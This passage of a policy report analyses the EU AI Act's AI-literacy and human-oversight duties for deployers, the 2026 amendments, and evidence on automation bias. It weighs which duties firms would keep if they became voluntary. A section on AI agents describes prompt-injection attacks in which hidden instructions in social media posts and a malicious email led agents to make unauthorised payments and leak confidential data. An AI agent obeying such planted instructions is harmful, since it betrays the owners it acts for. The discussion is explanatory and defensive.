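The cases of repeal give little sign that legal duties crowd out firms' own reasons to act. If the British duty had done so, fewer companies should have reported quarterly after repeal than before the duty existed, but far more did. The fall in detail is more troubling, because it suggests that the duty made the better reporters put in less effort without reducing the number of reports. Short and Toffel's finding also fits the crowding-out argument, though it concerns promises made under explicit threat and not ordinary legal duties.

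Rules that stop firms from lowering their promises can also backfire. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) tested a rule modelled on the Paris climate agreement, under which commitments cannot decrease over time, and found that it harmed cooperation. A binding minimum for everyone improved the results. A law that forbids AI developers from weakening their safety frameworks could similarly lead them to promise less at the start, unless it also sets a minimum for what the frameworks contain.

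There is better evidence from firms for the complaint that duties reward paperwork, including Quebec's training receipts and car makers' gaming of the emissions test. But voluntary schemes also produce paperwork, as Responsible Care's audits did. Lawmakers can often remove the paperwork and keep the duty, as Quebec did when it abolished its second training declaration.

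## What human oversight rules ask of deployers and whether training helps

In addition to the competence rule in Article 4, the AI Act says that an organisation using a high-risk AI system must put people in charge of overseeing it, and those people must meet a higher standard than staff in general. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting robotic surgery. The first three are on the Act's own list of sensitive uses. Surgical AI is high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates.

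### Three articles on oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

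A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a CV-sorting tool might add a screen that shows why the tool rejected an applicant, and instruct employers to have a recruiter read every twentieth rejected application. The instructions must also state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate.

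Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

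The Act does not define "necessary", just as it did not define "sufficient level" in the old Article 4. Article 26 is still stricter than Article 4, because the overseer must actually have the competence. A bank whose credit officer does not know when the scoring system fails could not easily defend itself with a course certificate. Article 26 also has no equivalent of Article 4's new sentence about guarantees.

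The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must then send the results to the supervisory authority. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants is exempt. It must still arrange human oversight, but it does not have to describe it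 to anyone in advance.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The law adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union did not change the wording of Article 26 or Article 14. Its list of amendments skips from Article 25 to Article 27, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act confirms this. But several other amendments affect when Article 26 applies and to whom.

The most important change is that the oversight rules have been delayed. They will apply to most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, including to systems that are not high-risk. In 2026, a company that sorts CVs with AI therefore has to support its recruiters' AI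 literacy, but the Act does not yet require it to give any of them the authority to overrule the tool.

Some deployers may escape Article 26 for longer. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply, until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption covers every copy of the same model. An employer could apparently buy a CV-sorting tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the same tool was already on sale in November 2027. Software changes often, so many exemptions may end quickly, but vendors will have a reason to describe updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

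The amendments also moved machinery out of the main part of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to EU machinery law by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a factory with AI-controlled machines will probably have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer, although workplace safety law still applies.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems must now also cover Article 26. The Commission could use them to define "necessary competence" precisely, or it could just accept a course certificate as enough.

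### The parts of oversight readiness

Here, oversight readiness means having named, trained people with the authority, time and tools to oversee an AI system. The table divides it into five parts, using the example of a bank that scores loan applications with AI.

| Part | Closest rule for deployers | Example at the bank | Can training supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people | A credit officer and a deputy | No |
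| Knowledge of the system's limits | Article 26 requires competence and training | The officer knows that scores are unreliable for recent immigrants | Mostly |
| Time | None, unless it counts as "necessary support" | Ten minutes for each doubtful application | No |
| Authority to override | Article 26 requires authority | The officer can approve a loan that the system rejected | No, but it can teach when to override |
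| Feedback on errors | None, though the duty to monitor comes close | Monthly figures on how past decisions turned out | No |

How long an officer can spend on each application depends on how the bank organises the work. Suppose the system scores 300 applications a day and one officer has seven hours to review them. That leaves 84 seconds for each, barely enough to open the file. If the officer reviews only the 42 applications closest to the cut-off, each gets ten minutes, but nobody looks at the other 258. The bank would have to check a random sample of those as well, because the system can also be wrong about applications far from the cut-off.

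Feedback is hard to arrange because, although the bank learns which borrowers fail to repay, it doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. An officer who wrongly accepts the system's rejections may go years without discovering a mistake. The bank could lend small amounts to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to see whether they repay. This costs money, but a training course can't provide the same feedback.

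### Green's case against oversight rules

Before the AI Act became law, the legal scholar Ben Green argued that rules like Article 26 rest on a false assumption. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

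An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends. A person with discretion to overrule the computer has real power, but Green found that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from algorithms' advice, mostly to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

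Article 26 is closest to the policies that call for meaningful input. According to Green, these policies expect overseers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to weigh other information without relying on the algorithm. Green argues that overseers can already disagree in most high-stakes settings, but that this doesn't improve decisions, and that the other expectations are either unlikely to help or extremely hard to meet.

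Green also objects that such rules can do harm. An agency may adopt a poor algorithm because a human will check it, and then blame that human when the algorithm goes wrong. If Green is right, full compliance with Article 26 could make a dangerous system look acceptable without making it safer.

The evidence is less one-sided than this conclusion suggests. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An override is also not always clearly a mistake, since a judge may know something about a defendant that the algorithm does not use. But these are reasons to test oversight in each setting, which is close to what Green recommends. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to produce evidence that its oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency used the algorithm. Article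 27 requires much less, because a deployer has to describe its oversight but doesn't have to show that it works or wait for approval.

### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran one of the larger tests of human oversight. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

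The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep money someone had lent them. They trained AI systems on the results to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used applicants' gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left both out. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from twelve pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system's advice and 477 had the generic system's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

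The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, while the generic system turned it into discrimination against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals mostly showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. So they ignored much of the system's useful advice and still picked up some of its bias.

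The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is reasonable, but the experiment is a weak test of what full compliance with Article 26 would achieve. The researchers did not train the professionals as overseers, and paid them to pick productive applicants rather than to prevent discrimination. The professionals earned only about five euros each, for predicting how strangers would do at sums or in a game.

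Real employers also reward performance, though. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Training could provide the guidance, but the company would have to provide the feedback and want its staff to act on what they had learned.

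### What training and expertise change

Training can raise people's AI literacy without clearly changing how they respond to AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a course in which people played the role of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Those who took it scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in a control group, and the largest gain was in their understanding of data. But they rated their ability to recognise persuasion by AI at 5.53, compared with 5.42 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. These ratings don't reliably show how people behave, since someone can become more careful without feeling more skilled, but they still suggest that an employer shouldn't take a higher literacy score as proof of better oversight.

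Knowing the subject seems to help somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions caused some of these errors. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. If people who tutor for a living are wrong about two-thirds of the time when the AI suggests a wrong label, a half-day course for new staff is unlikely to solve the problem.

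Doctors can also be misled, including by features that should help them check a model's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

| When the physician and the model disagreed | No supporting source | Supporting source |
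|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician held firm | 92% | 35% |

The physicians were much more likely to follow the model's advice, good or bad, when a source seemed to support it. The source's effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because physicians who already believed the model may have been quicker to decide that a source supported it. Still, the usual instruction to "check the sources" gives limited protection. These physicians had looked at the sources, and most who started with the right answer gave it up when a source seemed to contradict them.

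None of these experiments trained people on a system they oversee at work and then counted the errors they caught. A good test would randomly choose half of a company's overseers to practise on old cases, including some that the system got wrong. Several months later, researchers would insert known errors into the normal work of both groups. They would count how many errors each overseer caught and how often each overrode correct advice, because an overseer who overrides everything will catch every error but also reject all the correct advice.

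### Workload, incentives and system design

A well-trained overseer can still fail for lack of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, found that in about 7% of cases AI advice led people into errors they would probably not otherwise have made. Time pressure seemed to make these errors worse. The study did not find that it made them more common, but there were so few that it could easily have missed such an effect.

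Good use of AI can also take longer than working without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), in a review of earlier trials, describes one in which doctors with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, made better decisions about patients' care but needed more time. An employer that buys AI to save time may find that careful oversight uses up part of the saving, and will be tempted to cut the oversight.

Incentives can have the same effect as a lack of time. Suppose an insurance clerk can accept the system's recommendation with one click but has to spend ten minutes writing an explanation to override it. With a quota of 60 claims a day, the clerk will probably let doubtful recommendations through, whatever the training course taught. The insurer could also ask for explanations of a random sample of acceptances, so that accepting is not always easier than overriding.

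System design affects oversight too, but explanations and richer displays have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* also reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. People followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. They followed correct advice more often but got no better at spotting wrong advice.

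Across the four displays, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, correcting 9.7 errors per 100 trials and introducing 20.8. They would have made fewer mistakes by always following the AI, which the figures imply was right in about three quarters of all trials. Overriding can still be worthwhile if a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a needless override, as it might when the AI clears a patient who has cancer. When both mistakes do about the same harm, this kind of oversight makes results worse.

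Oversight looks much better when the system is rarely wrong. In a randomised trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) recorded 5,264 readings made with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them. Readers did worse because they adopted its error in 12 readings, which is a tenth of those cases and about one in 440 readings overall, so these readers resisted most of the bad advice.

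A more accurate system can also make people less watchful, as *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns. Better accuracy can still be worth it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, and the share of errors that overseers miss rises from 30% to 50%. The share of cases with an undetected error still falls from 1.2% to 1%, even though overseers now catch one error per 100 cases instead of 2.8. In this example the improvement comes entirely from the provider, and more training for the deployer's staff would at best restore the watchfulness they lost.

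### Supervising AI agents

Most of this research concerns people who receive a recommendation and then decide. AI agents act for the user, such as by reading emails, booking travel and paying invoices, often without asking for approval at each step. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, argues that this undermines the usual idea of AI literacy. Users cannot judge steps they aren't shown, and they cannot always reverse a payment or recover a deleted file. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, but it describes real attacks.

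In one type of attack, criminals hid instructions in public social media posts. When people's AI agents read the posts, the agents made cryptocurrency payments that their owners had not authorised. Researchers also showed that a single malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak an organisation's confidential data. Learning to check a chatbot's answers for mistakes would not have helped users here, because there was no answer to check.

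Nama therefore lists other things that people need to learn. They should understand how much authority they are giving an agent, how to monitor and limit the agent, and who is responsible if it causes harm. They should also know that outsiders can manipulate an agent through the material it reads, recognize when they are dealing with an agent rather than a person, and trust it neither too much nor too little. Training could teach much of this. For example, an accounts clerk can learn not to give an invoice agent access to the whole company's email.

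But the clerk can limit access only if the software allows it. Nama notes that many agents ask for permission with a single "Allow" button, and that their logs are written for software developers. An agent might also take 2,000 actions a day, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take almost 17 hours. The employer could instead have the agent wait for approval before any payment above 500 euros, let it handle reversible tasks alone, and have someone check a sample of those afterwards. If 40 actions a day need approval, the clerk can spend five minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours.

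The oversight articles only partly fit agents. Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system, which limits further damage but does not recover money the system has already sent. Many office agents are not high-risk. An agent that rejects job applicants falls under the listed high-risk uses, but one that pays invoices or answers customers usually does not. For agents that are not high-risk, the deployer's main competence duty under the Act is Article 4, which does not give anyone the authority to stop the agent.

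## Which deployer duties would survive as encouraged practices

Nobody has measured what firms would do if the EU turned all of the AI Act's competence and oversight duties for deployers into recommendations. Any prediction is therefore an inference from other fields, where firms mostly kept practices that were cheap, useful to themselves or demanded by outsiders.

The prediction is harder because the oversight duties for most high-risk systems don't apply yet. So many deployers have probably not named an overseer, let alone given that person time for the job. If lawmakers softened those duties now, they would be relying on encouragement to start a new practice, which has rarely worked.

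### Predictions for six practices

The ratings and results in the table are inferences.

| Practice | Benefit to the firm | Cost | Visibility and outside demand | Probable result without a binding duty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI training | Moderate | Low | Low | Most firms that offer it continue, but teach less about harm to others | Moderate |
| Role-specific training | High where the firm pays for mistakes | Moderate | Low, except in regulated sectors | It continues mainly where mistakes cost the firm money | Moderate |
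| Naming an overseer | Low | Very low | Low, unless a client asks | Many firms name someone, often without changing that person's work | Moderate |
| Time and authority to override | Low where mistakes harm others | High, every year | Very low | Most firms do not provide both | Fairly high |
| Monitoring with records | Moderate | Low for automatic logs, high for reading them | Low, except in regulated sectors | Software keeps logs that few people read | Low |
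| Reviewing errors | High for the firm's own losses | Moderate | Low | Firms review the errors that cost them money | Moderate |

Basic training is the duty most likely to survive as an encouraged practice. In Quebec, the closest precedent, most firms kept offering training after repeal. Interface cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 77% of employers planned to train or retrain staff to work alongside AI. This suggests that many employers expect to gain from training, though some may not follow through on their plans.

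The content of staff training could still change. Interface notes that corporate training often prioritizes productivity and tool use, while responsible use also requires staff to know a system's limits and the harm it can do. After the downgrade, firms might therefore offer as many courses as before but teach less about the people the AI system affects.

Authority to override is easy to write into a job description but hard to use, because each override takes time and goes against a system that the firm bought to save time. Like the Swedish audit, this work recurs every year, and outsiders can't see whether the firm has stopped doing it.

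The prediction about records is the least certain because it depends heavily on what vendors' software stores by default. A firm may also prefer not to keep a written list of errors it knew about, since a claimant could use it in court.

### A marketing agency, an employer and a bank

Three invented firms show how much the results could differ.

At a marketing agency where twelve employees write advertisements with a chatbot, a two-hour session on checking the chatbot's claims would take 24 hours of staff time, or 960 euros at the Commission's rate of 40 euros an hour. If publishing an invented claim would lose the agency a client worth 15,000 euros, the session would cover its cost by lowering the chance of that by 6.4 percentage points. That reduction seems realistic if staff rarely check facts now.

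The agency would therefore probably keep some training, though new employees might get it informally from a colleague. It might leave out the advice against pasting customers' personal data into the chatbot. The change would not affect oversight, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system in this use and the agency has no oversight duties for it.

The second firm is an employer with 400 staff and 6,000 job applications a year. Its AI tool passes the top 600 to recruiters and sets aside the other 5,400. Two hours of training for five recruiters costs 400 euros. Spending five minutes on each application the tool sets aside would take 450 hours and cost 18,000 euros a year. Reading a random tenth of them would cost 1,800 euros.

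The employer can afford the 1,800 euros but would gain little from spending it, because it still has 600 candidates to choose from and hardly needs another good one. A good applicant who is rejected loses the chance of a job and may never learn why. The employer would probably still give its recruiters the course, but no time to review the rejections. This prediction is less certain for employers that struggle to fill vacancies. A hospital short of nurses, for example, has good reason to check whether the tool is rejecting people with foreign diplomas.

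Banks have more reason to watch their systems. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were using AI, a figure that covers all uses, not only credit scoring. Suppose a bank loses 6,000 euros when a customer defaults on a 10,000-euro loan, and forgoes 600 euros of profit when it rejects someone who would have repaid. The bank then loses as much from one default as from rejecting ten good customers.

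Without the AI Act, this bank would very likely still train credit staff, keep logs and study defaults. It would put much less effort into finding people the system had wrongly rejected. An overseer there might have far more time and authority to stop a risky loan than to approve one the system had refused.

### Laws that would still bind these firms

Other laws would cover part of what these firms dropped, but not evenly.

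| Law | Marketing agency | Employer | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law on automated decisions | Rarely relevant to writing copy | Applies if the tool in effect rejects people | Applies if the score in effect decides |
| Financial rules on staff and credit checks | No | No | Yes, for most consumer credit |
| Works council rights, in Germany | Only if staff have elected a council | The same, and they cover hiring criteria | The same, mainly for tools that can monitor staff |
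| Liability for harm | Mostly to clients | Mostly for discrimination | For discrimination and unlawful use of data |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would give firms the strongest remaining reason to make human oversight meaningful. Its Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting "without any human intervention". Under official guidance from 2017, human involvement must be more than "a token review", so the rule still applies to an employer whose recruiter approves every ranking in seconds.

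Article 22 has wide exceptions. A firm may decide by machine alone if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article does not specify what the human reviewer must know about the system or how long a review must take.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. It ruled in 2023 that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. In 2025 it considered the case of an Austrian telephone operator that had refused a customer after an automated credit check. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports that the court found people in that position entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made.

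GDPR penalties can be large. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros, the second-largest GDPR fine so far according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber says its policies include human reviews, and it has appealed.

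The case also took a long time. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, dates the original complaint to 2020. More than 170 drivers complained, backed by a human rights organisation. A single job applicant who suspects that nobody read the application is much less likely to start such a case, so the employer in the example has very little chance of paying the very large fine it could face.

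Legislators may still weaken Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to it in a separate package on data law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of those changes from an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the package in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Britain has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, it has allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records.

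Banks must also follow consumer credit law. Article 33 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires member states to make lenders hold their staff to "an appropriate level of knowledge and competence". Authorities supervise compliance and can demand evidence of it. The standard covers credit products and consumer rights but does not mention AI, so a loan officer could meet it without knowing when the scoring system fails. The directive does not cover mortgages, but *Directive 2014/17/EU* (2014) sets its own minimum requirements for the staff who handle them.

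The consumer credit directive also covers automated credit checks. Article 18(8), in the copy on the legal website Lawplayer, gives consumers a right to human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. Member states must apply the new rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ CCD II*, 2023), so there is no record yet of how they work.

The right to have a person review a rejected loan application depends on consumers using it. Only about 4% of German employees at larger workplaces used their right to ask about pay. If the same share of 20,000 rejected borrowers asked for a review, the bank would have to review only 800 cases. At half an hour each, that would take 400 hours, about a quarter of one full-time employee's year.

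Financial law therefore does not replace the AI Act's oversight duty, nor does the Act treat it as doing so. The EBA compared the two sets of rules in 2025. A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the Act makes targeted exceptions for some requirements that overlap with financial law, but none for human oversight.

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have some say over AI in several countries, and Germany's are among the strongest. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Under section 95, it also needs the council's agreement to guidelines for selecting job applicants, including guidelines drawn up with AI. A council could use these powers to bargain for training, or for enough time to check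 a ranking. But it represents employees, not applicants or borrowers, and most small German workplaces have no council.

Liability covers harm after it has happened. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for damage from unlawful use of their data. EU equality law lets rejected applicants claim for discrimination. If they show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard to find because applicants seldom see how a tool ranked other people. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. They apply mainly to manufacturers and cover losses such as injury and damaged property, not a missed job or a refused loan.

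Downgrading the AI Act's oversight duty to a recommendation could also weaken liability. Someone suing an employer could no longer cite a breach of that duty as evidence of carelessness. A court might still treat an official recommendation as a guide to what a careful employer does, so precise recommendations would leave claimants better off than vague ones.

### What help deployers can get now

Firms can get much more help with training than with oversight. They can use the Commission's repository, its answers to common questions, and free courses such as Finland's *Elements of AI*. But Interface also points out that the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public. Employers will therefore struggle to find out whether a course improved anyone's work.

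Firms that want to know which duties apply to them can use online compliance checkers, most of which ask questions about an AI system and produce a short report. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited and which are high-risk, but far fewer covered deployers' duties.

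| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Which systems are high-risk (Article 6) | 10 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 6 |
| Deployers' duties for high-risk systems (Article 26) | 5 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 3 |

The Commission's checker covered Article 4 but not Article 26. Employers could learn from it that a hiring tool is high-risk without learning that they have to assign a competent overseer.

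The reports were also vague. Tao and colleagues collected 48 reports from the eight checkers that use questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging language, and for the Commission's checker the figure was 83%. Some hedging is reasonable, because the answer may depend on facts the checker doesn't have. But of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction a firm could carry out. Most of these named a duty without explaining how to meet it.

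Chatbot checkers covered more of the Act but were unreliable. One gave opposite answers about the same system depending on which language model it ran on, and a user's objection was enough to change an answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk". None of the twelve visibly checked whether users' answers made sense, so a firm that misunderstood a question could get a confident wrong result.

The study is a limited guide to what deployers experience. Tao and colleagues selected the checkers in September 2025, before the amendments, and some may have improved since. Their one high-risk test case was a company that provides CV-screening software, not an employer that uses it. Some checkers are meant only to classify systems, so leaving out later duties is not always a mistake. Still, the most popular checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so many firms probably get their first idea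 of the law from these tools.

The kind of help available makes the predicted split between training and oversight more likely. Free courses lower the cost of training, which firms would mostly do anyway, but leaflets and websites don't lower the cost of the recruiters' time that oversight requires.

### Options between a strict duty and encouragement

Lawmakers can set a rule that falls between a strict duty and a recommendation. The amended Article 4 is already such a rule, an obligation of means "rather than a purely voluntary model", according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

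**Records.** A duty of means is easier to enforce if firms must write down what they did. Interface proposes matching the records to how people use AI:

- For general awareness, the firm records that staff received training or something equivalent.
- For people whose job requires AI, it adds training on the particular system and a written explanation of why that training fits their roles and risks.
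- For people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, it documents their competence and their assignment, and reviews both at least once a year.

This would take the marketing agency perhaps an hour a year. The employer's records should also include how many rejections a recruiter read and how many the recruiter reversed, because an attendance list doesn't show whether the recruiter had time to review rejections or authority to reverse them. Even then, Quebec's experience with receipts suggests that keeping records can become all a firm does. Interface advises against certificates for AI literacy until there are validated tests, for much the same reason.

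A public disclosure rule could require the employer to publish those figures on its careers page. Applicants, unions and journalists could then compare employers, and a company that read none of its 5,400 rejections would have to report that. Recruiters might reverse a few trivial cases to improve the numbers, so someone would have to check a sample. Disclosure would do little at the agency, because nobody is waiting for the information.

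**Procurement conditions.** Public bodies could buy only from firms that have a trained overseer with time to do the job. American affirmative action rules for federal contractors worked this way, and in Miller's study their effect outlasted the contracts. Suppliers would have a strong reason to comply, since they could lose the contract, but the condition wouldn't reach firms that never sell to the state. Heavy paperwork could also shut out small bidders.

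Small firms fairly complain that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. If writing an oversight procedure costs 3,000 euros, a firm with ten employees pays 300 euros per employee and a firm with 500 pays six. But the number of employees is a poor guide to how many people an AI system affects. A recruitment agency with eight staff could rank 40,000 applicants a year, far more than an employer with 400 staff might. Exempting the agency from the duty would save it 3,000 euros, or 7.5 cents per applicant, and remove the protection from all 40,000.

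An exemption would do less harm if it depended on what the system decides and how many people those decisions affect. The marketing agency could then be exempt from all record-keeping at little risk to others. The recruitment agency would keep its oversight duty but could get a free template for the procedure, which would remove much of the fixed cost.

A law could recommend oversight now and make it binding later if too few firms adopted it. For example, it could impose the duty from January 2030 unless a survey in 2028 found that at least 70% of employers with ranking tools had someone reading a sample of the rejections. Car makers began to cut emissions faster as binding limits approached, so a believable date might get firms to start early.

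A shared target would have the same weakness as the car makers' 1998 promise, because no single employer could do much to reach 70%. Employers that met the standard early could be rewarded individually, for example with fewer inspections in the first years of the duty. The survey would also need to measure overseers' hours and reversals, or employers could pass it by naming an overseer who has no time for the job.

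The larger problem is whether firms would believe the date. The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on whether supporting measures such as technical standards were ready. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman notes, which are easier to plan for. But they postponed the original date only days before it arrived. An employer that had hired and trained an overseer for August 2026 spent the money sixteen months early, while competitors that waited lost nothing.
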